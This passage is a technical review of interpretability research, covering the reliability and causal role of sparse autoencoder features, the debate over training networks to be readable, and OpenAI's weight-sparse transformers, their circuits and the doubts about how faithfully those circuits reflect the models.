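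Stability is also harder to interpret when a concept lies on a curve. Two runs could place their directions at different points on the circle. If each run had four or more evenly spaced directions, every direction in one would be within 45 degrees of a direction in the other, so all of them would pass the usual test. But the directions would represent different arcs, and neither set would show that the concept is a circle.

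### Whether the network depends on the features

A feature can be reproducible and well described without the network using it. Researchers usually test whether the network uses a feature by removing it while the model processes a text. They subtract the feature's direction, multiplied by its current strength, and see how the output changes.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested the simplest features they could find, those that respond to one word and its variants. The expected effect of such a feature is known, since a feature for "refrigerator" ought to affect the score that the model gives to "refrigerator" as the next word. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and autoencoder, removing the single-word features lowered the word's score significantly more than removing other features of similar strength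 did.

This is partly built in, since the researchers selected features whose directions resemble the model's own vector for the word. They therefore compared them with other features that resemble word vectors just as closely, and the effect remained in eight of nine cases. Most of the effects were small, however, so "necessary" is a strong word for these features. About half of the features were for ordinary nouns, and removing one of these lowered the word's score by 0.063 on average, which reduces the odds of that word by about 6 percent.

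Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured larger effects on the text that activates each feature most strongly. They first used the weights alone to find features whose directions promote a group of related words, such as "freezer", "chilled" and "frozen". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models qualified, though this share depends on the thresholds chosen. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing such a feature typically changed the score of the word most closely tied to it by between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer. For other features of the same size, the score changed by at most 0.13.

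Some features have real and predictable effects, but their role in the network depends on which autoencoder produced them. Cho and colleagues matched 627 pairs of single-word features from two families of autoencoders, using two Gemma models. Removing features from one family disturbed later layers more than removing their counterparts from the other. Both features in a pair were for the same word in the same model, so the difference must come from how the autoencoders were trained. The method of enforcing sparsity does not seem to be the reason, because varying only that method reversed the difference. If even a feature for a single word has no fixed causal role, claims about the role of a feature for deception or flattery need checking with more than one autoencoder.

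### Three explanations for the failures

When an autoencoder fails to find a clean, repeatable feature, the problem could be the tool or the network, or there may be nothing definite to find.

Wentworth's explanation is that the tool looks for the wrong unit. On this view, the network has definite concepts, but they are loops, groups of directions or something nobody has described yet, which is a reason to work on better theory. The argument for changing networks is that ordinary training stores the concepts in a bad format, packing them too closely together or scattering them in disconnected pieces, as in the trained network that draws a skull. The remaining possibility is that the network has no definite concept at that point and blends many quantities, in which case neither a better tool nor a tidier copy of the network would reveal one.

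The explanations predict different results from the same experiments:

| Explanation | A better tool on the same network | The same tool on a network retrained for regularity |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | Finds many more repeatable concepts | Makes little difference |
| Bad format | Still misses them, or needs a complicated read-out | Finds many more |
| No definite concept | Finds nothing that recurs | Finds nothing, unless the retraining created the concept |

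Korznikov and colleagues' artificial features were definite, stored as directions and rarely active together, all of which an autoencoder assumes, yet most types of autoencoder missed nearly all of them. Directions were the right unit, and TopK found almost all of them when they were equally common, so the other types failed in the search. Poor recovery therefore doesn't prove that the format is bad, the concept is missing or the unit is wrong. Wentworth's explanation has to be widened to include tools that search badly for the right unit, and a theory of natural abstractions would not fix those tools.

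The comparison of autoencoder types on GPT-2 also suggests that some of the unreliability comes from the autoencoders themselves. On the same network, the share of features that almost never recur ranged from less than 1 percent to about 10 percent, depending on the type of autoencoder. A bad format in the network could make every type unreliable, but it would not by itself explain why some types are so much more reliable than others.

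Networks seem to contain at least some definite concepts. About half of the features in GPT-2's TopK dictionary recurred in nearly every run, while almost none did when the weights were random. Particular features, especially rare ones, may still not correspond to definite concepts.

The reproducible subspaces could have several explanations. The right unit may be a group of directions. The network may instead have squeezed many definite features into a small subspace, which would be a bad format. Gerasimov and colleagues produced the same pattern in artificial data by squeezing 20 features into a plane. A smooth blend with no preferred directions could also look the same. To tell these apart, researchers would have to examine how the activations are distributed inside the subspace. If they gather around a few directions, there are definite concepts to find. If they follow a loop, the loop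 is the unit. If they spread out evenly, there may be nothing more to extract. Gerasimov and colleagues took a first step with their artificial data. They grouped examples by what the stable features had failed to explain, and this partly recovered the 20 planted features.

None of these experiments tests the bad-format explanation directly, because retraining the autoencoder does not change how the network stores anything. A direct test would compare two networks that perform equally well on data with known concepts, one trained in the usual way and the other for regularity, as Sheppard and colleagues did with the butterfly. Researchers would train the same autoencoders on both networks and count the known concepts that the autoencoders recovered in every run. They would also need to check that the reconstructions were equally accurate, since a dictionary can be stable because it leaves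 out the difficult parts. Recovering many more concepts from the second network would be the best evidence so far for changing networks. Until someone runs such a test, improving the tools is the better-supported choice, because changing the autoencoder alone has already removed much of the instability.

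## Whether readable structure can be guessed or must be discovered

Researchers who change networks before trying to interpret them have to choose the change, and any choice is a guess about how concepts fit together. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao and colleagues, OpenAI, November 2025) describes one such change, in which transformers are trained with most of their weights forced to zero so that each part interacts with only a few others.

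Soon afterwards the dialogue *Why Not Just Train For Interpretability?*, apparently by Wentworth, appeared on the forum LessWrong. Its narrator holds that nobody can guess a readable design. One of the OpenAI researchers, apparently Leo Gao, took this for an indirect attack on the paper and replied in the comments, though the dialogue's author said the draft was much older. The two disagree about how much anyone can learn from a partly correct guess.

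### A map drawn without looking at the city

In the dialogue, a character called Simplicio proposes networks shaped like decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. If one tree is not general enough, he would train several and mix them. The narrator replies that people have tried this with random forests, which combine the answers of many trees and were popular in the 2000s. They perform unimpressively by today's standards, and although people could find some readable structure in them, nobody could simply read off what the pieces represented.

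Simplicio offers to adjust the design. The narrator compares this to drawing a completely wrong map of New York City, then trying to correct it without looking at the city or another map. The narrator says that a network trained on the world does divide into parts that make sense separately, but that the world determines what those parts are.

Wentworth had already used this argument against tools that treat neurons or directions as the natural unit. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* he also applied it to the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with a lot of computing power have repeatedly beaten hand-built AI systems. In his reading, the builders of those systems chose how to divide up a problem without discovering its natural divisions, and training later found those divisions but in a form people can't see.

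A second character, Sophisticus, proposes sparsity. He would penalise the total size of the activations, group the activations into clusters, and add another penalty on the weights. When asked for evidence, he points out that the world contains a lot of informational sparsity. The narrator agrees, but says that this supports none of the details. Penalising total size is a convenient way to get something sparse, though perhaps not the right sparse thing, and nothing shows that the activations of this architecture are what ought to be sparse. For each detail, the narrator wants evidence that rules out the alternatives.

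Without it, the narrator expects a wrong design to produce a mess, from which its builder learns only "the single bit that you didn't get it". Suppose a design has 20 details with two options each, and only one of the roughly one million combinations works. If a test shows only whether the whole design works, a researcher will need about half a million tests on average. The first failure provides far less than one bit, only about a millionth, because it was almost certain beforehand. But if every correct detail improves the result by itself, the researcher can change one detail at a time and finish in about 20 tests.

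The narrator's argument therefore assumes that a partly correct design looks no better than a wrong one, or that nobody could tell which part was correct. This assumption can be false. When a decision tree does poorly at separating the points above the line *y* = *x* from those below it, a plot of its mistakes shows them lined up along the diagonal, which suggests comparing the two variables directly. This failure provides much more than one bit of information, but it does so because the problem has two dimensions and is easy to plot. The narrator's complaint is that networks have far too many dimensions for this kind of patching, and nobody can plot the mistakes of a layer with 1,000 neurons in the same way.

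The map comparison also has a weakness. Although the designer has not looked at the city, training data give the network plenty of contact with reality, as one commenter noted. A constraint is more like a rule about which symbols a surveyor may use. Bad symbols can make the map hard to read or incomplete, but they don't make every street wrong.

### Two crude guesses

Gao replied that the narrator makes it sound as if researchers must guess a great deal correctly before making any progress, and that the evidence already rules out the strongest version of this claim. Sparse autoencoders rest on one crude guess, that concepts are active only occasionally. That guess is clearly not enough to identify the true concepts, and increasing sparsity past some point does harm. Even so, Gao argued, the features that autoencoders find seem closer to the true concepts than neurons are, though he could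 imagine a world in which autoencoders found random sparse garbage much more easily than anything meaningful.

The OpenAI work adds a second guess, that each concept interacts directly with few others. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post that also appears to be his, Gao separates the ideas:

- Activation sparsity means that each feature is active only occasionally.
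- Circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most other features.
- Weight sparsity means that most of the weights are zero. If the neurons and the channels between layers count as the features, this guarantees circuit sparsity.

According to Gao, behaviour that used to require a huge number of autoencoder features with tangled connections now has a simple description. He takes this as a sign that the second guess has again brought researchers slightly closer to the true concepts. He argues that anyone who believes in natural abstractions should think it worth adding constraints slowly and checking each time whether the model gets nicer.

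A thought experiment by a critic of sparse autoencoders shows how a second constraint might correct the first. In it, a network draws animals. Its early layers turn a request into fifty variables, such as furriness and tail length, and its later layers draw using only these variables. An autoencoder trained on the later layers might still find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", even though those layers don't treat a giraffe as a unit.

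Suppose there are 1,000 animals and each of the fifty variables controls one property of the drawing. If each animal has its own feature, only one feature is active at a time, whereas up to fifty variables can be active at once. A researcher who judged only by activation sparsity would therefore choose the animal features. But each animal feature has to set all fifty properties, which takes 50,000 connections in total, while the variables need only fifty. A researcher who also counted connections would have a strong reason to prefer the variables, which the network actually uses.

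A defender of autoencoders replied that language models differ because they perform a vast number of tasks, but only about one at a time. Each task's features would then rarely be active, even if many of them were active together during that task. This makes activation sparsity a more reasonable guess for language models than for the animal network, but still an incomplete one.

The guess about sparsity is also separate from the decision to change the network. An autoencoder builds the guess into the tool and leaves the network unchanged. Gao also mentions Jacobian autoencoders, which are meant to make the connections sparse as well. He chose weight sparsity because it ensures that the interactions are sparse. He describes having to train new models as a downside he accepts, and he is willing to guess wherever the guess is easiest to enforce. Wentworth's objection, if the dialogue is his,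 applies equally to guesses built into tools and guesses built into networks.

### When a near miss helps

Discovery needs assumptions as well. In *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, hisku cites a 2019 result by Locatello and colleagues that no method can learn separate, meaningful factors from unlabelled data without built-in assumptions. For example, if two independent quantities *u* and *v* follow the same bell curve centred on zero, then (*u* + *v*)/√2 and (*u* − *v*)/√2 are also independent and follow that curve, so no amount of data can reveal which pair generated it.

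If the two quantities are nearly always zero, the tie disappears, because both combinations are nonzero whenever either quantity is. A crude assumption of sparsity can therefore settle a question that the data alone leave open. It also gives graded feedback, at least in simple cases. Take a layer that stores features A and B as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1 when present. A researcher who doesn't know the directions tries different pairs of perpendicular axes. For each pair, the researcher adds up the sizes of the two coordinates and averages this over all inputs that contain A, B or both. If φ is the angle between the guessed axes and the true ones, from 0 to 45 degrees, and *c* is the share of these inputs that contain both features, the average is

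(1 − c) · (cos φ + sin φ) + 2c · cos φ

A lower value counts as sparser.

| Error in the axes | A and B never together | Together in 60 percent of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 10° | 1.16 | 1.65 |
| 20° | 1.28 | 1.64 |
| 45° | 1.41 | 1.41 |

When features A and B never occur together, every step towards the true axes improves the score, so a researcher can find them from any starting point. When the features occur together in 60 percent of the inputs, steps towards the true axes improve the score only within about 14 degrees of them. From further away, the score improves steadily towards axes that are 45 degrees off, and these get the best score of all. One of them stands for "A and B together".

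Both sides of the dispute describe real possibilities. The narrator's warning covers only part of the danger, because bad feedback can look like success as well as like a mess.

Sophisticus argues that the good case is the usual one. If natural abstractions are convergent, they should be fairly insensitive to the details of the learner, so a roughly correct design should be close enough to improve step by step. The narrator sees some merit in this argument but doubts that it will work in practice. Convergence makes an imperfect constraint less likely to destroy the concepts. Pythia and Mamba process text in quite different ways but still share many features.

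But the hypothesis is about which concepts a network learns, while the constraints are meant to improve how it stores them. Gao's conclusion also requires that the storage format become steadily more readable as a design approaches the right one, which the hypothesis doesn't imply. If anything, when very different designs all lead to the same concepts, finding those concepts in a network reveals little about which design is right. Evidence that readability improves gradually has to come from results with sparse autoencoders and sparse networks themselves.

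### Measuring closeness without the answer

Gao's claim that features are "closer" to the true concepts is hard to check because nobody has a list of those concepts. His group relies most on simplicity as a measure. The circuits in the weight-sparse models, meaning the smallest sets of parts that can still do a task, were roughly 16 times smaller than in dense models with similar losses. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in such models can also be explained, which isn't true of dense models. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues for trying to understand networks fully and counts increasingly simple and faithful circuits as progress.

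When the OpenAI researchers removed each circuit and left the rest of the network running, performance on the task fell severely. This suggests the circuits are faithful, meaning that the network uses them to do the task. But a simple, faithful circuit can still use odd concepts. The animal features in the thought experiment would be simple in one respect, and a network trained to keep only one feature active at a time might actually use them.

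A side effect that nobody trained for would be more persuasive evidence, and Gao and colleagues found one. When they made the weights sparser, the activations passed between layers also became sparser. The guesses that weights and activations should be sparse might have conflicted, but they supported each other. Part of the effect may be simple arithmetic, though, because a channel that receives input through few weights has fewer chances to be active.

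For anyone who accepts the natural abstraction hypothesis, agreement between networks is a better measure. If different learners arrive at the same concepts, units close to those concepts should match across learners, while units that only reflect one network's layout should not. By this measure Gao is right about autoencoders and neurons, because autoencoder features matched far better between Pythia and Mamba than neurons did.

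The same test is harder to use on constrained networks, which may agree only because they share a constraint. Agreement would mean more between networks with different constraints, such as one with sparse weights and one trained to have easily compressed activations. The test also assumes the natural abstraction hypothesis, so it can help someone choose between constraints but can't provide independent evidence that natural abstractions exist.

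Other researchers have given up measuring closeness. In late 2025 Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and would measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for problems the team wants to solve. Success on such a task is easy to recognise and doesn't depend on any list of true concepts. But it shows only that a method is useful where someone has tried it, so Wentworth's worry about units that work on ordinary photographs and fail on rare ones would remain.

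### A correct constraint should cost nothing

A third commenter in the thread, in *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, adds that a wrong guess may also produce a network that doesn't work. Deep learning succeeds because networks are free to organise concepts in whatever way helps, which people may not find simple. A light constraint leaves a network almost as messy as before, while a heavy one removes the freedom that made it capable. The commenter thinks researchers might find a useful level of constraint in between by trial and error, then learn enough from the somewhat weakened model to interpret more capable ones.

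Tree regularisation, a serious version of Simplicio's idea, fits this description fairly well. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* proposes adding a term to the training objective that penalises a network if only a complicated decision tree can imitate it. According to *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, networks trained this way were about as accurate as the best alternatives and much more accurate than plain decision trees. However, training took nearly twice as long, and the tree would still give a person only a rough idea of why the network made a particular decision.

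The commenter thinks the trade-off can be avoided, because a constraint hurts performance only if it interferes with the network's search for the true concepts. A constraint that matches part of the true structure would narrow the search and make the network both more readable and more capable. The idea is attractive because performance is easy to measure, so a researcher who knew nothing about the true concepts could still reject a constraint that made a network worse.

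The argument is sound up to a point. If C is the set of networks that satisfy a constraint and L is the loss, then

min L over C ≥ min L over all networks

and the two are equal exactly when some network in C is as good as the best network without the constraint. With perfect training, a constraint can never help, and a correct one costs nothing. Any gain comes from limited data and computing time. A layer that looks for a pattern of nine pixels anywhere in an image of 32 by 32 pixels needs nine weights if it uses the same ones at every position. A fully connected layer of that size has over a million and has to learn the pattern separately in each place. The thread contains a similar report about DNA, where building in a symmetry between the two strands made a model train far more quickly.

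However, performance can mislead in both directions as a test of a guess. A constraint may leave accuracy unchanged and still be wrong, because many different networks can be almost equally accurate. This gave the inventors of tree regularisation hope of finding readable networks with no loss of accuracy, but it also means that good accuracy doesn't show that the world has a tree structure. Guide Labs' *Interpretable Intelligence* describes an example from Vafa and colleagues, in which a transformer trained on New York taxi rides gives nearly perfect directions around Manhattan, yet its implied map of the city has impossible streets and roads that fly over other roads.

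Even a correct guess about the concepts can reduce performance. In the earlier example of three rare features in two neurons, requiring one feature per neuron matches how the world is divided, but it forces the network to drop a feature it could have kept by letting the directions overlap. The commenter's argument therefore confuses a constraint on format with a constraint on concepts. Adding a third neuron would remove the loss but make the network larger. A fair test would therefore compare networks of several sizes and separate the best performance a design can reach from the computing power needed to reach it.

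The commenter estimated that weight sparsity requires 100 to 1,000 times more computing power for training. Gao thought this was quite pessimistic, because his team had focused on making the method work and had not tried very hard to make it efficient. So the extra computing power needed today may reflect unoptimized software more than a wrong guess about which structure is readable. Gao added that a readable model 100 times behind the most advanced ones would still be very valuable for developing a theory of intelligence.

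Better performance doesn't guarantee readability either. Networks that apply the same weights at every position of an image have been very successful, but they still have many polysemantic neurons. A correct guess about one property of the world can leave the rest of a network as hard to read as before.

If the commenter is right, a successful guess would also be risky. Safety measures usually make a system slightly more expensive or less capable, which people in the field call the alignment tax. Here the tax would be negative, so developers would almost certainly adopt the constraint without any pressure. The commenter worries about the period when partial understanding makes AI systems more powerful but isn't yet enough to make them safe. In the most hopeful version, a readable GPT-3 or GPT-4 would have separate parts for modelling the world, planning and holding a goal. Developers could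 then enlarge the world model and choose the goal, though the commenter doubts that the parts would be so neatly separated.

Gao expects that even a full understanding of such a model would not greatly reduce the cost of training, and that researchers would achieve vastly more by putting the same effort directly into efficiency. He thinks predicting how a network generalises requires a different level of understanding from making training cheaper. If he is right, the danger is smaller, but readable networks are also less likely to pay for themselves, so developers have less reason to adopt them.

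### Results that would change minds

A blind trial could test the one-bit argument. One group would generate data from secret concepts. A second group would train networks on the data, choose constraints, and revise them over several rounds using only what it could measure, such as circuit size and agreement between runs. After each round, the first group would count how many of its concepts had become readable in the networks. If the count kept rising, the narrator would have to accept that guesses can improve without a theory. If the circuits kept shrinking while the count stayed flat, the second group would be like the researcher led to the wrong axes, and Gao's measure of progress would be in doubt.

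Some of the secret concepts should usually occur together, because sparsity is misleading in that case. Some networks should have a deliberately bad constraint, such as a tree shape, to show how a bad guess scores on the same measures.

To support the third view, researchers would need to find a constraint that lowers the loss for the same amount of computing power and also makes more concepts readable. Weight sparsity has not done this, although OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports that bigger, sparser models were more capable and had simpler circuits. That improvement came partly from size, so the constraint itself may still make models less capable.

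Anyone who wants to discover the structure first must also produce a constraint. They would need to derive it from a theory or from observations of the world, justify each detail, and show that it works better than sparsity. Wentworth and Lorell's work with commutative diagrams comes closest so far, but it points to sparse activations, the same crude guess autoencoder researchers made years earlier. If the theory also specified how sparse the activations should be, or which connections should be missing, researchers could build a network to that specification and train it alongside one of Gao's.

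## What networks built to be readable gain and lose

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are the most thorough attempt so far to build readable language models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models that learned to write Python code while training kept nearly all of their weights at zero. A person can follow some of the resulting circuits from input to answer. But the models need far more computing power than ordinary ones of the same ability, and a later replication found that circuits extracted this way can inaccurately reflect how the original model works.

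### Training with most weights at zero

After each training step, the procedure keeps the weights that are largest in magnitude in every matrix and sets the others to zero. If it keeps half of the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7, only 0.9 and −0.7 survive. A zeroed weight still receives updates, so it can return if an update makes it large enough. The model starts dense and becomes sparser over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero. Gao and colleagues also limited the activations mildly, keeping a quarter of them at each point.

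Transformer layers communicate through a running sum with a fixed number of channels. In a dense model, a neuron can read from and write to all of them without penalty. When each neuron has only a few connections, spreading one concept over many channels uses up connections that the model needs elsewhere, so training favours storing each concept in few channels.

To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quote, single or double, that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because the next token should be ".add" for a set and "+=" for a string.

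For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They gave every neuron and channel a switch. Switching one off freezes it at its average value over the training data, so it no longer carries information about the current text. A second round of training adjusts only the switches, to minimise

task loss + c · (number of parts left on)

where *c* sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. The target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 percent for the right continuation. The size of a circuit is the number of nonzero weights that connect the remaining parts. This is the measure behind the roughly sixteenfold difference from dense models.

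### From an opening quote to a closing one

The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive for either kind of opening quote. A second becomes positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and the second to copy its type, then raises the probability of the matching closing quote.

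Suppose, for illustration, that the opening quote gets an attention score of 5 and two other tokens get 0. The quote's share of the attention is then

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 2) ≈ 0.99

so the head outputs about +0.99 after a double quote and −0.99 after a single one. The words in between hardly matter.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. From this description, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But two open brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is below the threshold. The complete model did make this mistake on long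 lists. It also made the opposite mistake when an unmatched bracket in a comment came before a flat list.

These three circuits are among the best cases, because the team chose them for looking simple. It spent about a day working out each one by hand. The parts that close strings have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses nine. The six channels that count brackets have 283 connections, and other parts that the team left out of its description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without knowing the task in advance. Some concepts are still spread across several parts that also serve other functions.

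### Why sparse models are expensive

The estimate of 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, which Gao called pessimistic in the forum exchange, also appears in his team's paper. In the paper, it covers both training and running the models, compared with dense models of similar ability.

Some of the waste looks fixable. Many neurons die during training, and the procedure may be poor at finding the best weights to keep. But some of it comes from the hardware. Graphics chips multiply solid blocks of numbers very quickly, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On the widely used H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the general-purpose circuits manage about 60 trillion, a sixteenfold handicap before any other inefficiency. Gao and colleagues conclude that models with scattered zeros can never match the hardware efficiency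 of dense ones.

At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but the model worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and the model better, which is the team's main reason for optimism. Longer training also improves the model but generally makes circuits larger. The team found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists this as an open problem.

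### Whether the small circuits are real

A search that can switch off any part of a model may build a circuit the model never used. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on children's stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller than a dense model's. This held on two of three tasks, but on the third only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was modest.

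Drori then tried a nonsense task in which the right next word was "is" after a sentence about a boy and "when" after one about a girl. No model would have learned this rule from stories, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 parts that followed it with more than 95 percent accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 parts. A larger circuit is therefore only a weak sign that the model never learned the rule the circuit follows.

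In other cases, parts changed roles once the rest of the model was switched off. One responded to male names in the complete model but to female names in the circuit alone. In another circuit, an attention head that normally attends back to the name spread its attention evenly over the sentence.

The clearest failure was on sentences with two people, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The search used only sentences where the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the pronoun to the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. In 77 of Drori's 100 runs, the search reached the target. When both names had the same gender, many of these circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability, although the complete model gave it 81 percent on average.

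A commenter explained that this can happen when parts of the model cancel each other out. If one part adds 3 to a result and another subtracts 3, switching off both changes nothing, even though the model was using both. With thousands of parts to choose from, a search can find cancellations that produce nearly any answer. The commenter suggested testing circuits by switching off random or deliberately difficult selections of the parts outside the circuit.

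This casts more doubt on the sixteenfold figure than on the quote and bracket circuits. Drori set switched-off parts to zero, which gave smaller circuits, but later thought that setting them to their averages, as OpenAI did, might have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits would fail the strictest tests too. But the bracket circuit predicted errors in the complete model, which would be unlikely if the circuit were an artifact of the search.

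*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* avoids the search altogether by studying one weight at a time. A language model looks at the places in a text where deleting a weight matters most, then writes a short rule that describes them. The researchers delete the weight and restore it only where the rule applies. If CE₀ is the loss of the intact model, CE₋ the loss without the weight and CE_f the loss with this partial repair, then

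recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / (CE₋ − CE₀)

If deleting a weight adds 0.010 to the loss, and restoring it only where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.002, recovery is 0.8. A good rule has a recovery of at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text, and restoring the weight everywhere else must achieve little. In a sparse model, 9.6 percent of the nonzero weights reliably passed this test on new text, compared with 1.5 percent in a dense model with the same design and training text. OpenAI's sparse model reached 15 percent. Most nonzero weights still have no short explanation, even in the sparse models.

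### Fewer active neurons

Builders can also leave the weights alone and change the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. An earlier design called SoLU, which made strongly active neurons suppress weak ones, increased the share of neurons that each responded to a single concept without making the language model worse. But its inventors warned that the other concepts might still be present but fainter.

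Stricter limits on neuron activity leave less of a network's computation hidden. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained five-layer models on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each neuron layer to be active for any token. They then had a language model describe 100 neurons and use each description to predict which new examples would activate the neuron.

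| Model | Neurons per layer | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 56.5% |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 60.5% |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 66.7% |
| Eight active neurons | 8,192 | 86.6% |

Guessing would give 50 percent. Extra width helps a little, and the limit on active neurons helps much more. The readable model needs eight times as many neurons as a dense one with the same loss, a much lower price than for sparse weights, although these models are tiny. Across 35 models, the loss was roughly

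1.70 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where *M* is the width relative to the smallest model and *K* the number of active neurons. According to this formula, cutting *K* from 64 to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same.

A readable network is also useful for testing tools, because researchers know which vectors each layer adds together. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, giving it the correct sparsity and number of entries. Its directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465 with the true directions. A transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output, reached 0.709. These results add to the evidence that autoencoders can miss concepts even when their assumptions are right, and suggest that transcoders may be a better tool for ordinary networks.

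Earlier results had suggested that readable neurons harm a network's performance. Facebook AI's *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* (2020) describes image classifiers trained with an extra reward or penalty for class selectivity, a neuron's preference for one category, such as cats. Penalizing selectivity could improve accuracy by more than 2 percent, while rewarding it quickly made the networks worse. Less selective networks were also more robust to blur and noise, though easier to fool with deliberately altered images.

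But class selectivity is a poor measure of readability. A neuron that detects wheels has a clear meaning, yet it responds to cars, lorries and bicycles, so it isn't very selective. Making it respond to only one class would prevent the network from using it to recognise the others. The networks with eight active neurons learned their own concepts, with no penalty tying those concepts to the final answer, and they matched the dense model's loss by using more neurons. The 2020 result is therefore good evidence against forcing neurons to represent the answer categories, but weak evidence that readable neurons are harmful in general.

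### Named concepts and separate compartments

A concept bottleneck sets a network's concepts in advance. The network first estimates whether an image contains features such as "yellow legs" and "blue wings", then uses only those estimates to predict whether the bird is a barn swallow. Experts or language models usually supply the list of concepts, which may leave out some that the task needs.

MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026) reports a way to take the list of concepts from the network itself. A sparse autoencoder extracts features from a trained vision model, and a language model that can process images describes them and marks which training images contain each one. The researchers then train a bottleneck to recognise these concepts and insert it into the original model, which can use only five of them for each prediction. In tests on identifying bird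 species and skin lesions, the resulting model was more accurate than other concept bottleneck models but less accurate than models without a bottleneck.

The limit of five is partly a defence against leakage, in which a network passes extra information through its concept scores. For example, a score of 0.91 for "yellow legs" might mean a short beak and 0.94 a long one, while a person would read both as "yes". The researchers consider leakage unsolved. The method also inherits the autoencoder's mistakes, and the original model may have used its concepts quite differently from how the new bottleneck uses them.

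A trainer could confine each kind of knowledge to its own part of the network instead of naming individual concepts. A commenter on the dialogue about guessing readable designs proposed labelling the training data by subject. For each example, only a shared core and the parts assigned to that subject would be active, so training could not spread the knowledge anywhere else. Answering a question about Python would then take less compute, because it would use only a small model that contains no facts about towns in New Jersey.

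The commenter reported no results. Someone would still have to choose the subjects, and separate parts might each learn the same general skill, as in a mixture of experts. Separating the parts also doesn't guarantee that each one is readable, since Korznikov and colleagues note that mixture-of-experts models still have polysemantic units.

### Two motifs in a DNA model

In the same thread, a practitioner described spending several months making a DNA language model easier to read. The main change was an activation function that kept activations sparse, non-negative and at a fixed norm. The model trained well without an extra penalty, and many of its neurons matched recognisable biological concepts.

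The practitioner had hoped to find one neuron for CRP and another for FNR, two DNA patterns of 22 letters each. Instead, the model had groups of neurons, each responding to one position within a pattern. It handled CRP well without having one direction for the whole pattern. A probe trained to find CRP might still have found such a direction by adding up the position neurons.

The most useful tool turned out to be a plain table of similarities. If aᵢ is the list of activations at position *i* of a sequence, the table contains

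Gᵢⱼ = aᵢ · aⱼ

for every pair of positions. The similarity often depended mainly on the distance between two positions, which shows up as stripes parallel to the table's diagonal. Repeating structures, such as the protein shape called a beta-barrel, produced a different pattern. The practitioner doubted that sparse activations, sparse weights or autoencoders would ever have revealed this so clearly. The table assumes almost nothing about the unit of representation, whereas each of those methods begins with a guess about it.

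The same tables for a given protein looked alike in this small DNA model and in a much larger transformer trained on proteins, which is an informal hint that very different networks converge. But the table did not show everything. DNA can be read from either of its two strands, and ordinary versions of the model learned many features that ignored which strand was being read. Versions with this symmetry built in trained faster but never seemed to learn such features, so the constraint changed what the network represented even though it was correct about DNA.

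This is one person's account, without published measurements, but it shows that a network can become more readable without containing the units its builder expected.

### Bridges to an ordinary model

If a readable network forms different concepts from ordinary networks, studying it reveals little about them. OpenAI's bridges are meant to connect the two kinds of network. Gao and colleagues took a trained dense model and trained a sparse model alongside it, with a pair of translators before every attention and neuron layer. One translator converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other converts them back.

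Training requires the bridges to translate accurately between the dense and sparse models, and requires mixtures of the two models to match the original dense model's output. For example, the dense model might run the first three layers and the sparse model the rest, or the other way round. Each bridge resembles a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary entries are the channels of a working model, so a researcher can also see how the entries interact.

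Gao and colleagues tested two channels. In a prompt with a double-quoted string, they changed the sparse model's quote channel to the value it would have for a single quote, translated the change and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. They also altered a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's output shifted in the expected direction, but less strongly.

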